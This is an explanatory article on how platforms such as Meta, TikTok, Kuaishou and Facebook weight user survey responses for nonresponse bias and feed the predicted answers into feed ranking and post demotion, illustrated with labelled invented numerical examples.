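Real users differ in many ways, so a platform has to estimate each person's propensity from several characteristics, which statisticians call covariates. Bakhshi and colleagues used age group, region, time since joining, and how much each person watches and engages. Their method, the covariate balancing propensity score, chooses propensities that make the weighted respondents resemble the people they are meant to represent. For each covariate X and estimated propensity π, the aim is:

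sum of X/π over respondents = sum of X over everyone asked

In the invented example, the 200 heavy users who replied each have a weight of 10, so their weights add up to the 2,000 heavy users on the platform. Bakhshi and colleagues print a slightly different equation. It requires the predicted number of replies to match the actual number for each covariate, which is the rule used to fit an ordinary logistic regression. A team copying the method would also need the balancing condition.

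To test the result, Bakhshi and colleagues calculated a standardised mean difference for each covariate. This is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which puts covariates such as age and viewing time on the same scale. After weighting, every difference was below 0.1, a common threshold. In the example, heavy users are 56% of respondents but 20% of the base, so the standardised difference is about 0.8 before weighting and zero afterwards. The weighting would pass the test if it brought the share of heavy users to within about four percentage points of 20%.

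Very small propensities also make the estimate noisy. Someone with an estimated 0.1% chance of replying gets a weight of 1,000, so a random tap from that person to get rid of the survey counts as much as 100 heavy users' answers. Bakhshi and colleagues trimmed extreme propensities, which usually means dropping the people who have them. Zhang and colleagues instead set a minimum propensity, which caps the weights. Both methods reduce noise but bring back some of the bias. In the example, a minimum of 4% lowers the light users' weight from 50 to 25 and raises the estimate from 56% to 60%.

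With more covariates, some combinations of characteristics will have very few respondents. Duan and colleagues started with more than 20 characteristics and kept two, usually job-seeking status and activity level, because that pair changed the score most. Weighting lowered LinkedIn's score by 6.5 points in the United States, 10.9 in Germany and 0.6 in India, so comparing the raw scores of Germany and India would have misjudged the difference by about ten points. Duan and colleagues say they do not know how much bias was left.

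### When satisfaction affects who answers

The correction in the example worked because, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to reply. Suppose instead that satisfied light users reply at 3% and dissatisfied ones at 1%. The platform still gets 160 replies from light users, but 120 of those now come from satisfied users. Their overall response rate is still 2%, so the weight for light users is still 50. The weighted estimate is (160 × 10 + 120 × 50)/10,000, or 76%, while the true rate is still 56%.

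Weighting by user type can't repair this, because the distortion lies within a type. The balance test doesn't detect it either, because the weighted share of heavy users is exactly 20%, as it should be, even though the estimate is 20 points too high. A platform could weight the light users' answers correctly if it knew the 3% and 1% rates, but to learn those rates it would need to know how satisfied the users who didn't answer were.

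Weighting can do somewhat better if it uses behaviour related to satisfaction. Suppose 80% of satisfied light users finish the video and 20% of dissatisfied ones do. The response rate among light users is then 2.6% for those who finished and 1.4% for those who didn't. Weighting these two groups separately lowers the estimate from 76% to 70%, so more than half of the error remains. The covariates that Bakhshi and colleagues list describe the user, not the user's reaction to the video. However, Meta recorded watch time and skips for each answer and could have added them.

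A better check is to use another route to reach some of the people who didn't reply, which Duan and colleagues consider necessary for finding out how much bias remains. Meta could, for example, pay a few hundred of them, chosen at random, to answer and compare their answers with those of the people who replied the first time. In January 2026, Meta still listed reducing bias in how it samples and delivers surveys as future work.

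Comparing two versions of an app cancels out nonresponse bias only if the bias is the same in both. Duan and colleagues warn that it may not be. People who dislike a redesign are more likely to answer a survey in the new version than in the old one, so the redesign can look worse than it is.

### TikTok's Unbiased Survey Modeling

TikTok uses weights both to train and to evaluate its survey model. Yu and colleagues do this for the satisfaction survey and the suitability survey, which they call the "inappropriate" survey. They identify two biases. Response bias arises because some users are more willing to answer than others. Exposure bias arises because most videos appear without a survey, so the model learns from a small and possibly unusual set of views.

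A "survey-submit model" is used to correct for response bias. It predicts how likely a user is to answer a survey after a particular video. Its inputs include demographics, how much engagement the video has had, and how many surveys the user has answered before, which is one of the most important. Each answer's weight is 1 divided by the prediction. The weights vary by video as well as by user, so they can account for videos that attract unusually many replies, but they can't fully correct for a user who replies only after enjoying a video.

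The paper derives the weights from an equation that multiplies the chance that someone who answers likes the video by the chance that they answer at all. Taken literally, this product is the share of all surveys that come back with a "like" (2.4% in the first version of the example above), so it counts everyone who ignored the survey as not liking the video. Even so, dividing by the chance of answering is the standard correction.

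Yu and colleagues compared the weighted model with an unweighted one. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the model ranked every complaint above every other answer. The average error is how far the model overestimates (+) or underestimates (−) the overall complaint rate.

| Survey | AUC, unweighted | AUC, weighted | Average error, unweighted | Average error, weighted |
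|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.742 | 0.766 | +6.2% | −5.0% |
| Sexual content | 0.753 | 0.781 | +14.7% | +2.3% |
| Inappropriate | 0.785 | 0.796 | +8.1% | −3.1% |

The weighted model ranks answers better on all three surveys. Its average error is much smaller for sexual content, but for satisfaction it mostly turns an overestimate into an underestimate. Yu and colleagues used the weights in evaluation as well as in training, so the comparison is fair only if they tested both models with the same weights. They also found that the weighted model did better for users who were unlikely to answer, but these users had all answered, and they may differ from people who never do.

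To correct for exposure bias, Yu and colleagues train a "teacher" model whose inputs include what users did after a video appeared, such as liking, disliking or reporting it. The teacher estimates how users would have answered a survey they didn't get. A "student" model then learns from the real answers and the teacher's more confident estimates, and TikTok uses the student to rank videos. The extra inputs raised the teacher's AUC by 1.6% to 1.8%. Because there are no survey answers for the videos users weren't asked about, Yu and colleagues tested the student partly on predicting dislikes and reports, and it improved on that measure. The test favours the student, though, because its teacher had used dislikes and reports as inputs.

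In online A/B tests, the response correction reduced the share of survey answers that reported sexual content by 1.44% and the share that called a video inappropriate by 3.53%. These are presumably relative changes, so a 3.53% reduction would lower a share of 5% to about 4.8%. When Yu and colleagues also weighted the answers used to measure the outcome, reported sexual content fell by 3.9%, which suggests that people who seldom answer benefited more. However, the same survey-submit model supplied the weights for both training and measurement, so a mistake in its estimates could affect both.

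Dislikes and reports are better evidence here, because every user has those buttons and the survey-submit model isn't used to count them. They fell by between 1% and 2.27% compared with a version of TikTok that didn't use the approach. Yu and colleagues credit the survey model with post-launch reductions of 1.75% in reports, 2.57% in dislikes and 2.06% in the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate.

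## Turning answers into a ranking score

Even after a platform collects and weights survey answers, nearly all views have no answer. A survey prediction model has to estimate the missing answers before the user watches, because the platform uses those estimates to decide what to show.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Zhao and others in which YouTube predicts survey responses with a deep neural network and ranks videos by several objectives at once, some of them for satisfaction. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a 2020 paper by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google, describes a similar system, in which one model predicts each user's satisfaction with each item and the ranking system combines its output with predictions of engagement. More recent designs differ mainly in the inputs they give the model and in how they use its output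 to build the feed.

### Labels and features

Each answer becomes a training example with a label, which the model should predict, and features, which it may use to make that prediction.

The simplest label is 1 for a favourable answer and 0 for an unfavourable one. TikTok uses a separate label for each option on its suitability survey. If Dana ticks "hateful", her answer is labelled 1 for the model's "hateful" output and 0 for "spammy", "uninteresting" and the rest. TikTok can then weight a predicted "hateful" answer differently from a predicted "uninteresting" one.

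Each of Kuaishou's labels pairs a video that satisfied someone with one that didn't. The model only has to learn which of the two should rank higher, which is enough to order a feed. But pairs would be scarce if both answers had to come from the same person, because at Kuaishou's rates, Dana's brother, who watches 140 videos a day, would answer about one survey every ten weeks.

TikTok's model uses numerical summaries and basic attributes of the user, the video and its author as features. Yu and colleagues tested each feature by setting it to zero and measuring how much the model's AUC fell. It fell most for language, region and device. On their own, these mostly describe the viewer, so they can help the model learn that users in one region complain more than users in another. That raises its AUC but doesn't help it choose between two videos for Dana.

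Yu and colleagues therefore pay more attention to a second measure, the AUC calculated separately for each user and then averaged. Too few users answer more than one survey to calculate this from survey answers, so the measure uses likes, shares, dislikes and reports instead. Adding network modules, including one that makes special use of language, region and device, raised the ordinary AUC for the satisfaction survey from 0.742 to 0.772 and the per-user measure from 0.700 to 0.712. For the suitability survey, the ordinary AUC rose from 0.785 to 0.804, but the per-user measure hardly changed, from 0.699 to 0.700. The two measures use different outcomes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the gain in ordinary AUC came from telling users apart.

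### Meta's Reels model

The main ranking model for Reels already predicts how Dana will engage with each candidate video. Meta trains a small extra layer on survey answers about interest. The layer takes those predictions as inputs, along with new features describing the video and the user's behaviour and interests. Because the main model has learned from an enormous number of views, the layer has relatively little left to learn, and a few thousand answers a day can be enough to train it.

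Meta doesn't publish the layer's weights, but an invented one shows how it could work. Suppose it uses only three predictions:

z = −1.6 + 10·p(like) + 100·p(repost) − 75·p(reply)

predicted chance of a favourable answer = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The second line turns z, which can be any number, into a probability. Dana had a 10% chance of liking the parking video, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 2% chance of replying, so z is −1.1 and the predicted chance is 25%. For the radiator guide, those chances were 12%, 2% and 1%, so z is 0.85 and the predicted chance is 70%. Twitter's published weights put the parking video first because they rewarded replies. In this layer, replies count against a video because people in the invented survey data disliked the videos that attracted replies.

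Meta compared its real layer with an older rule that inferred interests from past engagement. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of videos flagged as matches that really match the viewer's interests, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the system finds, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. These percentages are consistent only if about 393 of every 1,000 videos are real matches, which gives the following counts.

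| Out of 1,000 videos | Older rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 214 | 133 |
| Wrongly flagged as matches | 191 | 152 |
| Correctly passed over | 417 | 455 |

The survey model finds 82 more matches than the older rule and raises 39 fewer false alarms. However, the older rule is a weak baseline. It is right about 595 videos out of 1,000, while a system that called every video a mismatch would be right about 607, though it would find nothing to recommend. More than a third of the videos that the survey model flags as matches are actually mismatches.

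### Meta's return-intention model

Bakhshi and colleagues predict answers to Meta's return question with a logistic regression. It has the same form as the invented layer above but many more inputs, including predicted engagement, recent engagement rates, information about the content, the user's past interactions with similar material, and signs of negative feedback. Training penalizes large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit quirks of a small sample.

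The training data leave out neutral answers, so the model estimates the chance that someone who takes a side will answer favourably. In use, however, it scores every video, including those that would leave most viewers indifferent. Suppose that of 100 viewers, 32 would return for more posts like a certain video, 10 wouldn't, and 58 don't care. An accurate model would predict 32/42, or 0.76. For another video, 70 would return, 25 wouldn't, and 5 don't care, so the model would predict 70/95, or 0.74. The second video gets the lower score even though more than twice as many viewers would return for more posts like it.

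Dropping the neutral answers raised the model's AUC, but if Bakhshi and colleagues also dropped them from the test data, part of the gain could come from an easier test. A model can more easily separate people who liked a video from people who disliked it when the data excludes people who felt neutral.

### Kuaishou's EASQ

Kuaishou trains its main ranking model directly on survey answers, using Li and colleagues' method, EASQ (End-to-End Alignment of user Satisfaction via Questionnaire). In earlier systems such as Zhang and colleagues' SAQRec, one model predicted satisfaction and another system used its output. Li and colleagues object that the satisfaction model learns offline and can't keep adapting to new answers.

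A model trained on both survey answers and viewing behavior gets roughly 10,000 views' worth of watch times, likes and skips for each answer. If all of this data adjusts the same parameters, the answers have almost no effect. EASQ therefore gives the answers some parameters of their own.

At the bottom of the network, a large matrix W₀ converts the features x of a user and a video into a form that the rest of the network can use. EASQ adds a small correction:

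W₀x + BAx

B and A are thin matrices, as in the technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If W₀ had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would contain a million parameters, while B and A at a width of 8 would contain 16,000 in total, few enough to train on sparse answers. The network then splits into a main branch, which produces the ranking score, and a satisfaction branch. Both branches use the full sum, but errors in predicting behaviour don't change B and A, and errors in predicting satisfaction don't change W₀.

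The satisfaction branch learns from pairs. If it gives a score s⁺ to the video that satisfied someone and s⁻ to the one that didn't, its penalty is:

−log(1/(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺)))

The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the satisfying video's score is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. Training reduces the penalty by raising the satisfying video's score relative to the other video's.

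Li and colleagues add a second way for the answers to influence the main branch, beyond the small correction. It is a penalty adapted from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on people's choices between two replies. The penalty pushes the main branch to rank the satisfying video higher, and pushes harder where the main branch favours that video less strongly than the satisfaction branch does. Ordinary DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, whereas EASQ compares the main branch with the satisfaction branch, which changes as new answers arrive.

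This comparison also gives some protection against careless answers, because the push is weaker when the satisfaction branch disagrees with the label on a pair. But the effect is small at the setting Li and colleagues use. Suppose the main branch scores both videos equally. If the satisfaction branch scores the satisfying video seven times as high as the other, the push has a relative strength of 0.55. If it scores the other video seven times as high instead, the strength is 0.45.

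In offline tests on two parts of the app, EASQ put a satisfying video first in 47.7% and 51.1% of lists, compared with 43.8% and 47.0% for a ranker that simply added the answers to its training data. Li and colleagues also rebuilt SAQRec, the older two-stage method, on their own framework, and it reached 46.9% and 48.1%. SAQRec therefore achieved most of EASQ's improvement in the first part of the app but only about a quarter of it in the second. Removing the LoRA correction reduced EASQ's performance more than removing either the DPO penalty or the multiple specialist networks in each branch.

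When Dana opens the app, Kuaishou ranks videos by the output of the main branch alone. It uses the satisfaction branch only in training, where the survey answers change the whole ranking formula by an amount that depends on the training settings. The ranking score therefore has no separate survey term whose weight an outsider could ask about.

### Relearning engagement

A model whose inputs are mostly engagement predictions can use only the information in those predictions. In the invented layer, a video of a friendly street party would get the same 25% as the parking video if it had the same chances of a like, a repost and a reply, however much Dana would enjoy it. A platform that surveys its users could therefore still end up with a slightly different measure of engagement.

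The objection has limits. In the same example, the layer reverses Twitter's order without any new inputs, because survey answers set the weights. How far a real model departs from engagement depends on whether the engagement predictions differ consistently between videos people value and videos they merely react to.

Bakhshi and colleagues reply that answers to the return question were only weakly linked to engagement. The mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, was less than 0.15 for every engagement signal. That still leaves room for considerable overlap, because for two normally distributed quantities, a mutual information of 0.15 nats corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. More importantly, the figure concerns people's answers, whereas the feed uses the model's predictions of them. If the answers had nothing to do with engagement,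 a model whose inputs are engagement predictions couldn't predict them.

Lv, Hogg and colleagues on the Reels team make a different argument in a 2025 abstract in the *Wednesday Poster Session* of ACM RecSys, a conference on recommender systems. They point out that rules based on past engagement are prone to feedback loops. A system shows Dana videos of quarrels, she watches some, and it then predicts that quarrels interest her. A survey can partly break this loop by letting her say that they don't, though the feed still determines which videos she is asked about.

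*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another Kuaishou paper, provides better evidence. It compares EASQ with EMER, a ranker that learns only from behaviour. EASQ's ranking matched users' behaviour less closely than EMER's on seven of eight measures, including clicks, watch time and shares. For clicks, the per-user AUC was 0.672 for EASQ and 0.706 for EMER. Other differences between the two systems could explain some of this, but it is what one would expect if the survey answers had moved the ranking away from engagement.

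Shao and colleagues' own method, UAME, takes its training labels from predicted behaviour and uses questionnaires only as a check. The model estimates its uncertainty for each video, which tends to be high when the behavioural predictions conflict, as when a video is likely to be watched to the end but unlikely to be liked. Across 3 million samples, this uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the mismatch between the behavioural and questionnaire rankings. Surveys and engagement thus seem to disagree most when engagement signals conflict with each other. A layer like Meta's can detect these conflicts because its inputs include the conflicting predictions.

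A more direct test would be to correlate the survey predictions with the existing ranking scores for the same videos. If the correlation were close to 1, the survey term would hardly change the feed, whatever its weight.

### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its survey models' predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with people's actual answers, though better results were possible in some cases. At that level, the predictions account for about 4% of the variance in the answers (0.2 squared). The rest comes from things the model doesn't capture, including the respondent's mood and careless taps.

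Predictions this weak can still be useful because a feed picks from many candidates. If predictions and answers follow a normal distribution, the top tenth of posts by prediction averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean prediction. Multiplying by the correlation of 0.2 gives an average answer about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose half of all posts are worth Dana's time. The share would be about 64% in the top tenth by prediction and 36% in the bottom tenth. That difference would matter to a platform that shows billions of posts a day, but many highly ranked posts still wouldn't be worth Dana's time.

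Other published figures are much higher than 0.2, but some of the difference comes from how researchers measure accuracy. The Reels counts imply a correlation of about 0.41 between the model's predictions and people's answers, up from 0.14 for the older rule. TikTok's AUC for its satisfaction survey is 0.77 after weighting. Under a standard normal model, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22 if 5% of answers were complaints, and about 0.46 if half were. To compare two models, a reader needs to know how common the predicted answer is as well as the headline figure.

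Average accuracy can also hide large differences. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model performed differently across users and types of content, such as cats and politics. They suggested collecting extra answers where a model does badly. A platform should therefore check a model's accuracy on political posts before using its predictions to demote them, since good overall accuracy might come mostly from other content.

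### Noisy answers and calibration

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may answer at random, and leave the problem to future work. Random answers make a model look worse than it is. If people's answers about the same video on two occasions had a correlation of 0.5, a model that predicted their settled opinions perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with their answers on one occasion. A model with a measured correlation of 0.2 would then have a correlation of about 0.28 with their settled opinions.

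They also distort calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match real frequencies. If a calibrated model predicts 0.70 for many views, about 70% of those views should get a favourable answer. Suppose one respondent in five taps "yes" or "no" at random. A video that everyone likes then gets 90% favourable answers, and one that nobody likes gets 10%. A model trained on these answers learns to keep its predictions between 10% and 90%, so they match the answers but not what people think.

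This noise leaves the order of the videos unchanged, so a platform that only sorts by prediction loses little accuracy. It matters more if the platform treats videos above a fixed cut-off differently from those below it. In this example, a prediction of 0.76 means about 83% of viewers like the video, and a prediction of 0.38 means 35% do. If careless answers became more common, the same cut-offs would correspond to different percentages, even though the feed and its users had not changed.

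### Language models as predictors

Language models may suit this task because they can use what a post says as well as how people react to it. The closest published attempt, *Aplaud* (2026), adapts a shared language model to each person with a small set of personal parameters, then predicts that person's survey answers. But it works on datasets in which everyone answers the same questions, and it doesn't rank anything. On a video app, two users rarely answer about the same video, and most users never answer at all.

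Heavy computation and missing information are further obstacles. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a language model that received each post as text and predicted whether a member would click. It did well in early offline tests but never beat LinkedIn's existing model in live use. A member's history took up tens of thousands of tokens, the units of text that language models process, and the model didn't always make good use of numbers such as like counts. It did well on posts from strangers but poorly on posts from a member's network, because it was hard to describe in words how close two people were. A model built the same way to predict survey answers would face the same difficulties.

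Other projects use language models to describe the content or the user. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model labelled the values expressed in 4,503 Twitter posts, and its labels were closer to the consensus of human annotators than a single annotator's labels were. The test slightly favours the language model, because the model was compared with the average of the whole group, while each annotator was compared with the average of the others, which is noisier. A consensus label is a quality measure, so it doesn't predict Dana's answer.

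Labels like these could still be useful inputs to a survey prediction model. At the same ACM RecSys session, Long, Wang and colleagues reported that language models outperformed human raters at labelling subtle attributes of short videos, such as their "vibe". Such a label could distinguish the street party from the parking dispute even if both had the same engagement predictions, which would partly answer the objection about relearning engagement.

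Researchers can also use surveys to check a language model's output. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) used a language model to summarise people's interests from the videos they had watched, and surveyed thousands of users in the United States about the results. More than 80% said that the model's label summarised their videos "very closely" or "extremely closely", and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. The gap is a reminder that an accurate description of what someone has watched doesn't always describe what they want. The most common errors included outdated interests and interests inferred from occasional viewing.

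### Where the prediction enters the ranking

Most of these systems apply the survey prediction late, to the shortlist from earlier stages. TikTok adds its predicted answers to the ranking score as weighted terms and then picks the top 8 to 10 videos. A term added at this stage can reorder the shortlist, but it can't bring back a video that an earlier stage left out.

Meta therefore also uses its Reels survey model before ranking, to help find candidate videos. It combines the model's predictions into a profile of each user's interests and uses the profile to find more candidates. It also trains some of the models that fetch candidates to imitate the survey model's predictions. Because these models learn from predictions rather than people's answers, they can copy the survey model's mistakes, and those mistakes can affect which videos are considered for ranking.

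For the return question, Bakhshi and colleagues build the cut-offs of 0.76 and 0.38 into a formula. If p is the predicted chance of a favourable answer, then:

final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost = α if p is above 0.76, and otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38, and otherwise 0

The platform chooses α and β. Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.5, and Dana's shortlist has three videos. Video A is a celebrity gossip clip, B is a bread-making lesson, and C is the parking dispute.

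| Video | Base score | Prediction | Change | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.5 × (0.38 − 0.20) = −0.09 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.55 | none | 0.74 |

The order changes from A, C, B to B, C, A. The parking video (C) stays second.

Small changes can alter the ranking. If α were 0.03, B would score 0.73 and the parking video would come first. If B's prediction were 0.75 instead of 0.80, B would get no boost and finish last, because the full boost starts at 0.76. Demotion, by contrast, grows gradually as the prediction falls. A video with a prediction of 0.37 loses only 0.005, and one with a prediction of zero loses 0.19, nearly four times the size of the boost.

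A weighted term like TikTok's could produce the same order. With a weight of 0.25 on the prediction, the scores would be 0.85 for A, 0.90 for B and about 0.88 for C. But every small difference between middling predictions would also affect the scores, and a weak model is least informative in that range. Bakhshi and colleagues' neutral zone avoids this, but it treats predictions of 0.40 and 0.75 alike.

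They chose the cut-offs based on error rates. Above 0.76, the model's predictions of a favourable answer are right about 80% of the time. Below 0.38, they aimed for its predictions of an unfavourable answer to be right 60% of the time. Leaving neutral answers aside, about one boost in five and two demotions in five therefore contradict the answer the viewer would have given. The sliding scale limits the harm, since mistakes should be most common just below 0.38, where the demotion is smallest.

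## Demoting posts by predicted disapproval

Platforms can use survey answers in moderation in several ways. They can train a model on the answers to predict which posts people will disapprove of, then demote those posts. They can use the answers to decide how strongly to demote posts flagged by a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories such as clickbait or hate speech. They can also ask viewers about flagged posts to learn what viewers lose when the classifier is wrong. TikTok trains a model on its suitability survey, but the best-documented cases are Facebook's. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress more than 1,300 internal documents, now known as the Facebook Papers.

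### Asking about one post at a time

Facebook used surveys to demote posts years before it announced "worth your time". As Tas and Chiraphadhanakul (2015) explained in *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*, the company showed people two posts and asked which they would rather see. If most people preferred the other post to a viral hoax, Facebook would show the hoax lower in everyone's feed. If they chose the viral post, its ranking stayed the same.

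This method needs no prediction model, but it needs many answers about each post. Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of people a day. If 30,000 answers covered 100 viral posts, each post would get 300, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. If they covered a million posts, at least 97% would get no answers. The result also depends on the other post in the pair, because a harmless video can lose to a friend's wedding photo.

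### The "bad for the world" experiments

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people, a finding that alarmed some employees. According to an internal analysis quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the problem was mainly in the top 1 to 2% of posts by reach, where "bad" answers were more common than average and "good" answers were less common.

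Those posts matter a lot because so many people see them. But the finding doesn't prove that engagement-based ranking spreads bad posts. Widely seen posts usually come from strangers or publishers, while a post with a small audience may be a cousin's holiday photo, which hardly anyone would call bad for the world. To tell whether the ranking or the kind of post explains the finding, Facebook would have had to compare posts of the same kind that reached different numbers of people.

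The team then trained a model to predict the chance that a user would call a post bad for the world, and demoted posts that scored high. The company called this prediction P(Bad for the World). In early tests, the demotions reduced the visibility of objectionable posts. The team wrote in an internal summary that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," a metric executives watched closely, and that this had motivated it to try something else.

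In the second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. People saw a greater number of objectionable posts than in the first experiment, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook eventually approved this version. Roose and colleagues give no figures for either experiment, so we can't tell how many more objectionable posts the company accepted, or how many sessions it kept by doing so. Roddy Lindsay, a start-up founder writing in The Information that week, argued that Facebook should have accepted the short-term loss.

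Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that no change to News Feed is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the newspaper's sources had no decision-making authority. The first part of this reply is compatible with the team's summary, because a fall in sessions can be the deciding reason for rejecting a model without being the only one, and sessions are a different measure from time spent. When senators asked in April 2021 whether the company had tried and dropped metrics other than engagement, Facebook (2021) answered similarly that its evaluation of employees "does not turn on any single goal or metric".

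Sessions were a routine part of the test. Facebook staff planning to try out demotions in countries at risk of violence listed inflammatory content, misinformation and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions" among the outcomes they would measure. MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions", Facebook's weighted count of comments, reactions and similar activity.

### Fewer posts or weaker demotions

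Some invented numbers show what Facebook may have given up. Suppose 200 posts would each get 1,000 views. Of the viewers of each post, 60% would call it bad for the world if it was among the worst 50, and 30% would if it was among the other 150. Suppose also that the worst posts bring people back more often, leading to one extra session per 100 views, while the others lead to one per 200.

| | Demote the worst 50 by 80% | Demote all 200 by 20% |
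|---|---|---|
| Views removed | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Views left for each of the worst 50 | 200 | 800 |
| Removed views that users would have called bad | 24,000 | 15,000 |
| Other removed views | 16,000 | 25,000 |
| Sessions lost | 400 | 250 |

Both policies remove 40,000 views, but the broad policy leaves each of the worst posts with four times as many views as the other policy does. It also removes more views that nobody would have objected to. Counting only the removed views would miss these differences.

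The broad policy saves 150 sessions, but the platform could save just as many by demoting only the worst 50 posts by 50% instead of 80%. That would also remove 15,000 "bad" views and lose 250 sessions, and it would leave the other 150 posts alone. Demoting more posts helps only if the milder posts bring fewer sessions per "bad" view than the worst posts do. If the milder posts brought one session for every 500 views, the broad policy would lose 160 sessions, while the narrow one would still lose 250 for the same reduction in "bad" views. Facebook's second model may therefore have been a better design, or its demotion may simply have been weaker overall. A platform could find out by testing a third version that demotes the original posts less strongly, though an experiment can miss a small drop in sessions.

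A platform demotes a post by cutting its score, and the effect on views depends on the scores of competing posts. The example simplifies this by assuming that a 20% demotion removes 20% of a post's views. If the next post in Dana's feed has a score of 1, a post with a score of 1.1 falls to 0.88 after a 20% cut and loses its place. A viral post with a score of 4 falls to 3.2 and stays on top, and only the 80% cut, to 0.8, moves it down. According to internal documents described by Nieman Lab (2021), a few Facebook posts had scores as high as a billion, so they could stay at the top of a feed even after Facebook halved their scores. Weak demotions may therefore have the least effect on extremely popular posts, which users were most likely to call bad for the world.

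### Political posts, comments and the "X" button

Facebook also tested its "worth your time" survey question, which doesn't mention harm. For 15 days in 2020, it added predicted answers to this question when ranking political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The test had no rule targeting false posts, which lost views because other political posts ranked above them.

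The 12% doesn't show how much the survey contributed. Misinformation tends to attract comments and shares, so almost any new ranking term would reduce its views somewhat by making engagement count for less. A fair comparison would be a feed that only put less weight on comments. The title of an internal paper, "Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time", suggests that Facebook predicted the answers from engagement. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, a guide by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin on the technology site Gizmodo, describes the paper as announcing an experiment to raise political posts that were worth people's time. That experiment may well be the same project.

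For comments, Facebook asked, "Was the comment above high or low quality?" In 2019 it compared the answers with a model's predictions in 20 countries. Comments that people rated highly scored lower on measures of bullying and incivility and were more likely to get a "love" reaction. The models reportedly performed well in languages other than English. This is useful because a company can survey users in languages for which it has few trained raters. But "low quality" can describe a cruel comment or a badly spelled one, so a model trained on the answers could demote people for writing in a second language.

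The "p(dislike)" model worked the other way round. Facebook trained it on what people did, mainly tapping the "X" in the corner of a post to dismiss it, and used surveys to judge the result. Negative reactions are rare, at about one for every 200 positive ones. Compared with a control group, the model changed four measures:

- "Worth your time" rose by 3.3%.
- "Helps to understand political issues" rose by 3.9%.
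- "Leads to useful political discussions" rose by 4.3%.
- The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%.

This is better evidence than a survey model's score on the survey it was trained on. Facebook didn't train p(dislike) on any of the three questions, so the improvement can't come from learning how people answer them. However, organised groups can skew the training data by tapping the "X" in bulk. One defence is to count disapproval only when it comes from different sorts of people. Facebook found that diverse negative reactions, totalled across an account's posts, identified low-quality content. Using them raised answers to "is this high quality" by more than 2%.

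Facebook brought parts of this work into its ordinary ranking of political posts. In August 2021, it announced that it was testing a ranking that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares and more to predicted negative feedback (Stepanov and Gupta 2021, *Political Content in Feeds*). In May 2022, it reported that people in the tests said they were seeing less content they did not find valuable. That July, it reduced the weight on comments and shares worldwide, and in April 2023 it said it was giving more weight to surveys about what people found informative, meaningful or worth their time.

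The May 2022 result is weak evidence that Facebook judged individual posts well. Someone tired of politics would give the same answer if Facebook had removed political posts at random. The change also hurt news publishers, as the company had warned it might. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined reactions to publishers' posts over those years. It compared them with how much the publishers posted and how people reacted to other content, to rule out simpler explanations for the decline.

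### Setting the strength of an existing classifier

A score of 0.9 from a clickbait classifier means that a post is very likely clickbait. The score doesn't measure how much viewers mind, so the platform still has to decide whether to demote the post by 10% or by 80%. Surveys can inform that decision without the platform having to train a new model. The Gizmodo guide describes another internal Facebook paper, "Integrity Tradeoffs", as weighing content that is worth people's time against content that the company demotes.

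One simple method is to ask viewers whether posts at each level of the classifier's score were worth their time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50% of viewers say yes for an average post, 45% for posts with a clickbait score between 0.5 and 0.7, and 20% for posts above 0.9. The platform could demote each group in proportion to how far it falls below the average, which would be 10% (5/50) for the first group and 60% (30/50) for the second. It could then test somewhat stronger and weaker demotions and ask people whether they find the resulting feeds more worthwhile.

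The method fails when viewers don't notice the harm or when it falls on other people. If 70% of viewers find a post about a false cancer cure worth their time, the shortfall is negative, and the formula would promote the post. A platform can therefore use surveys to set the strength of demotion for clickbait, spam and dull reposts, which mainly harm the people who see them, but it needs another basis for medical falsehoods or incitement.

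### What viewers lose when a demotion is wrong

According to the Gizmodo guide, an internal Facebook paper titled "Downside Metrics: Viewer-Side Collateral Damage Measures" discusses how to measure and limit the damage that demotions do to people's feeds. Ordinary surveys rarely capture this damage, because few people see the demoted posts. A platform can measure it by switching the demotion off for a small random group. It can then ask these users about posts it would otherwise have demoted, and ask everyone else about the posts that took their place.

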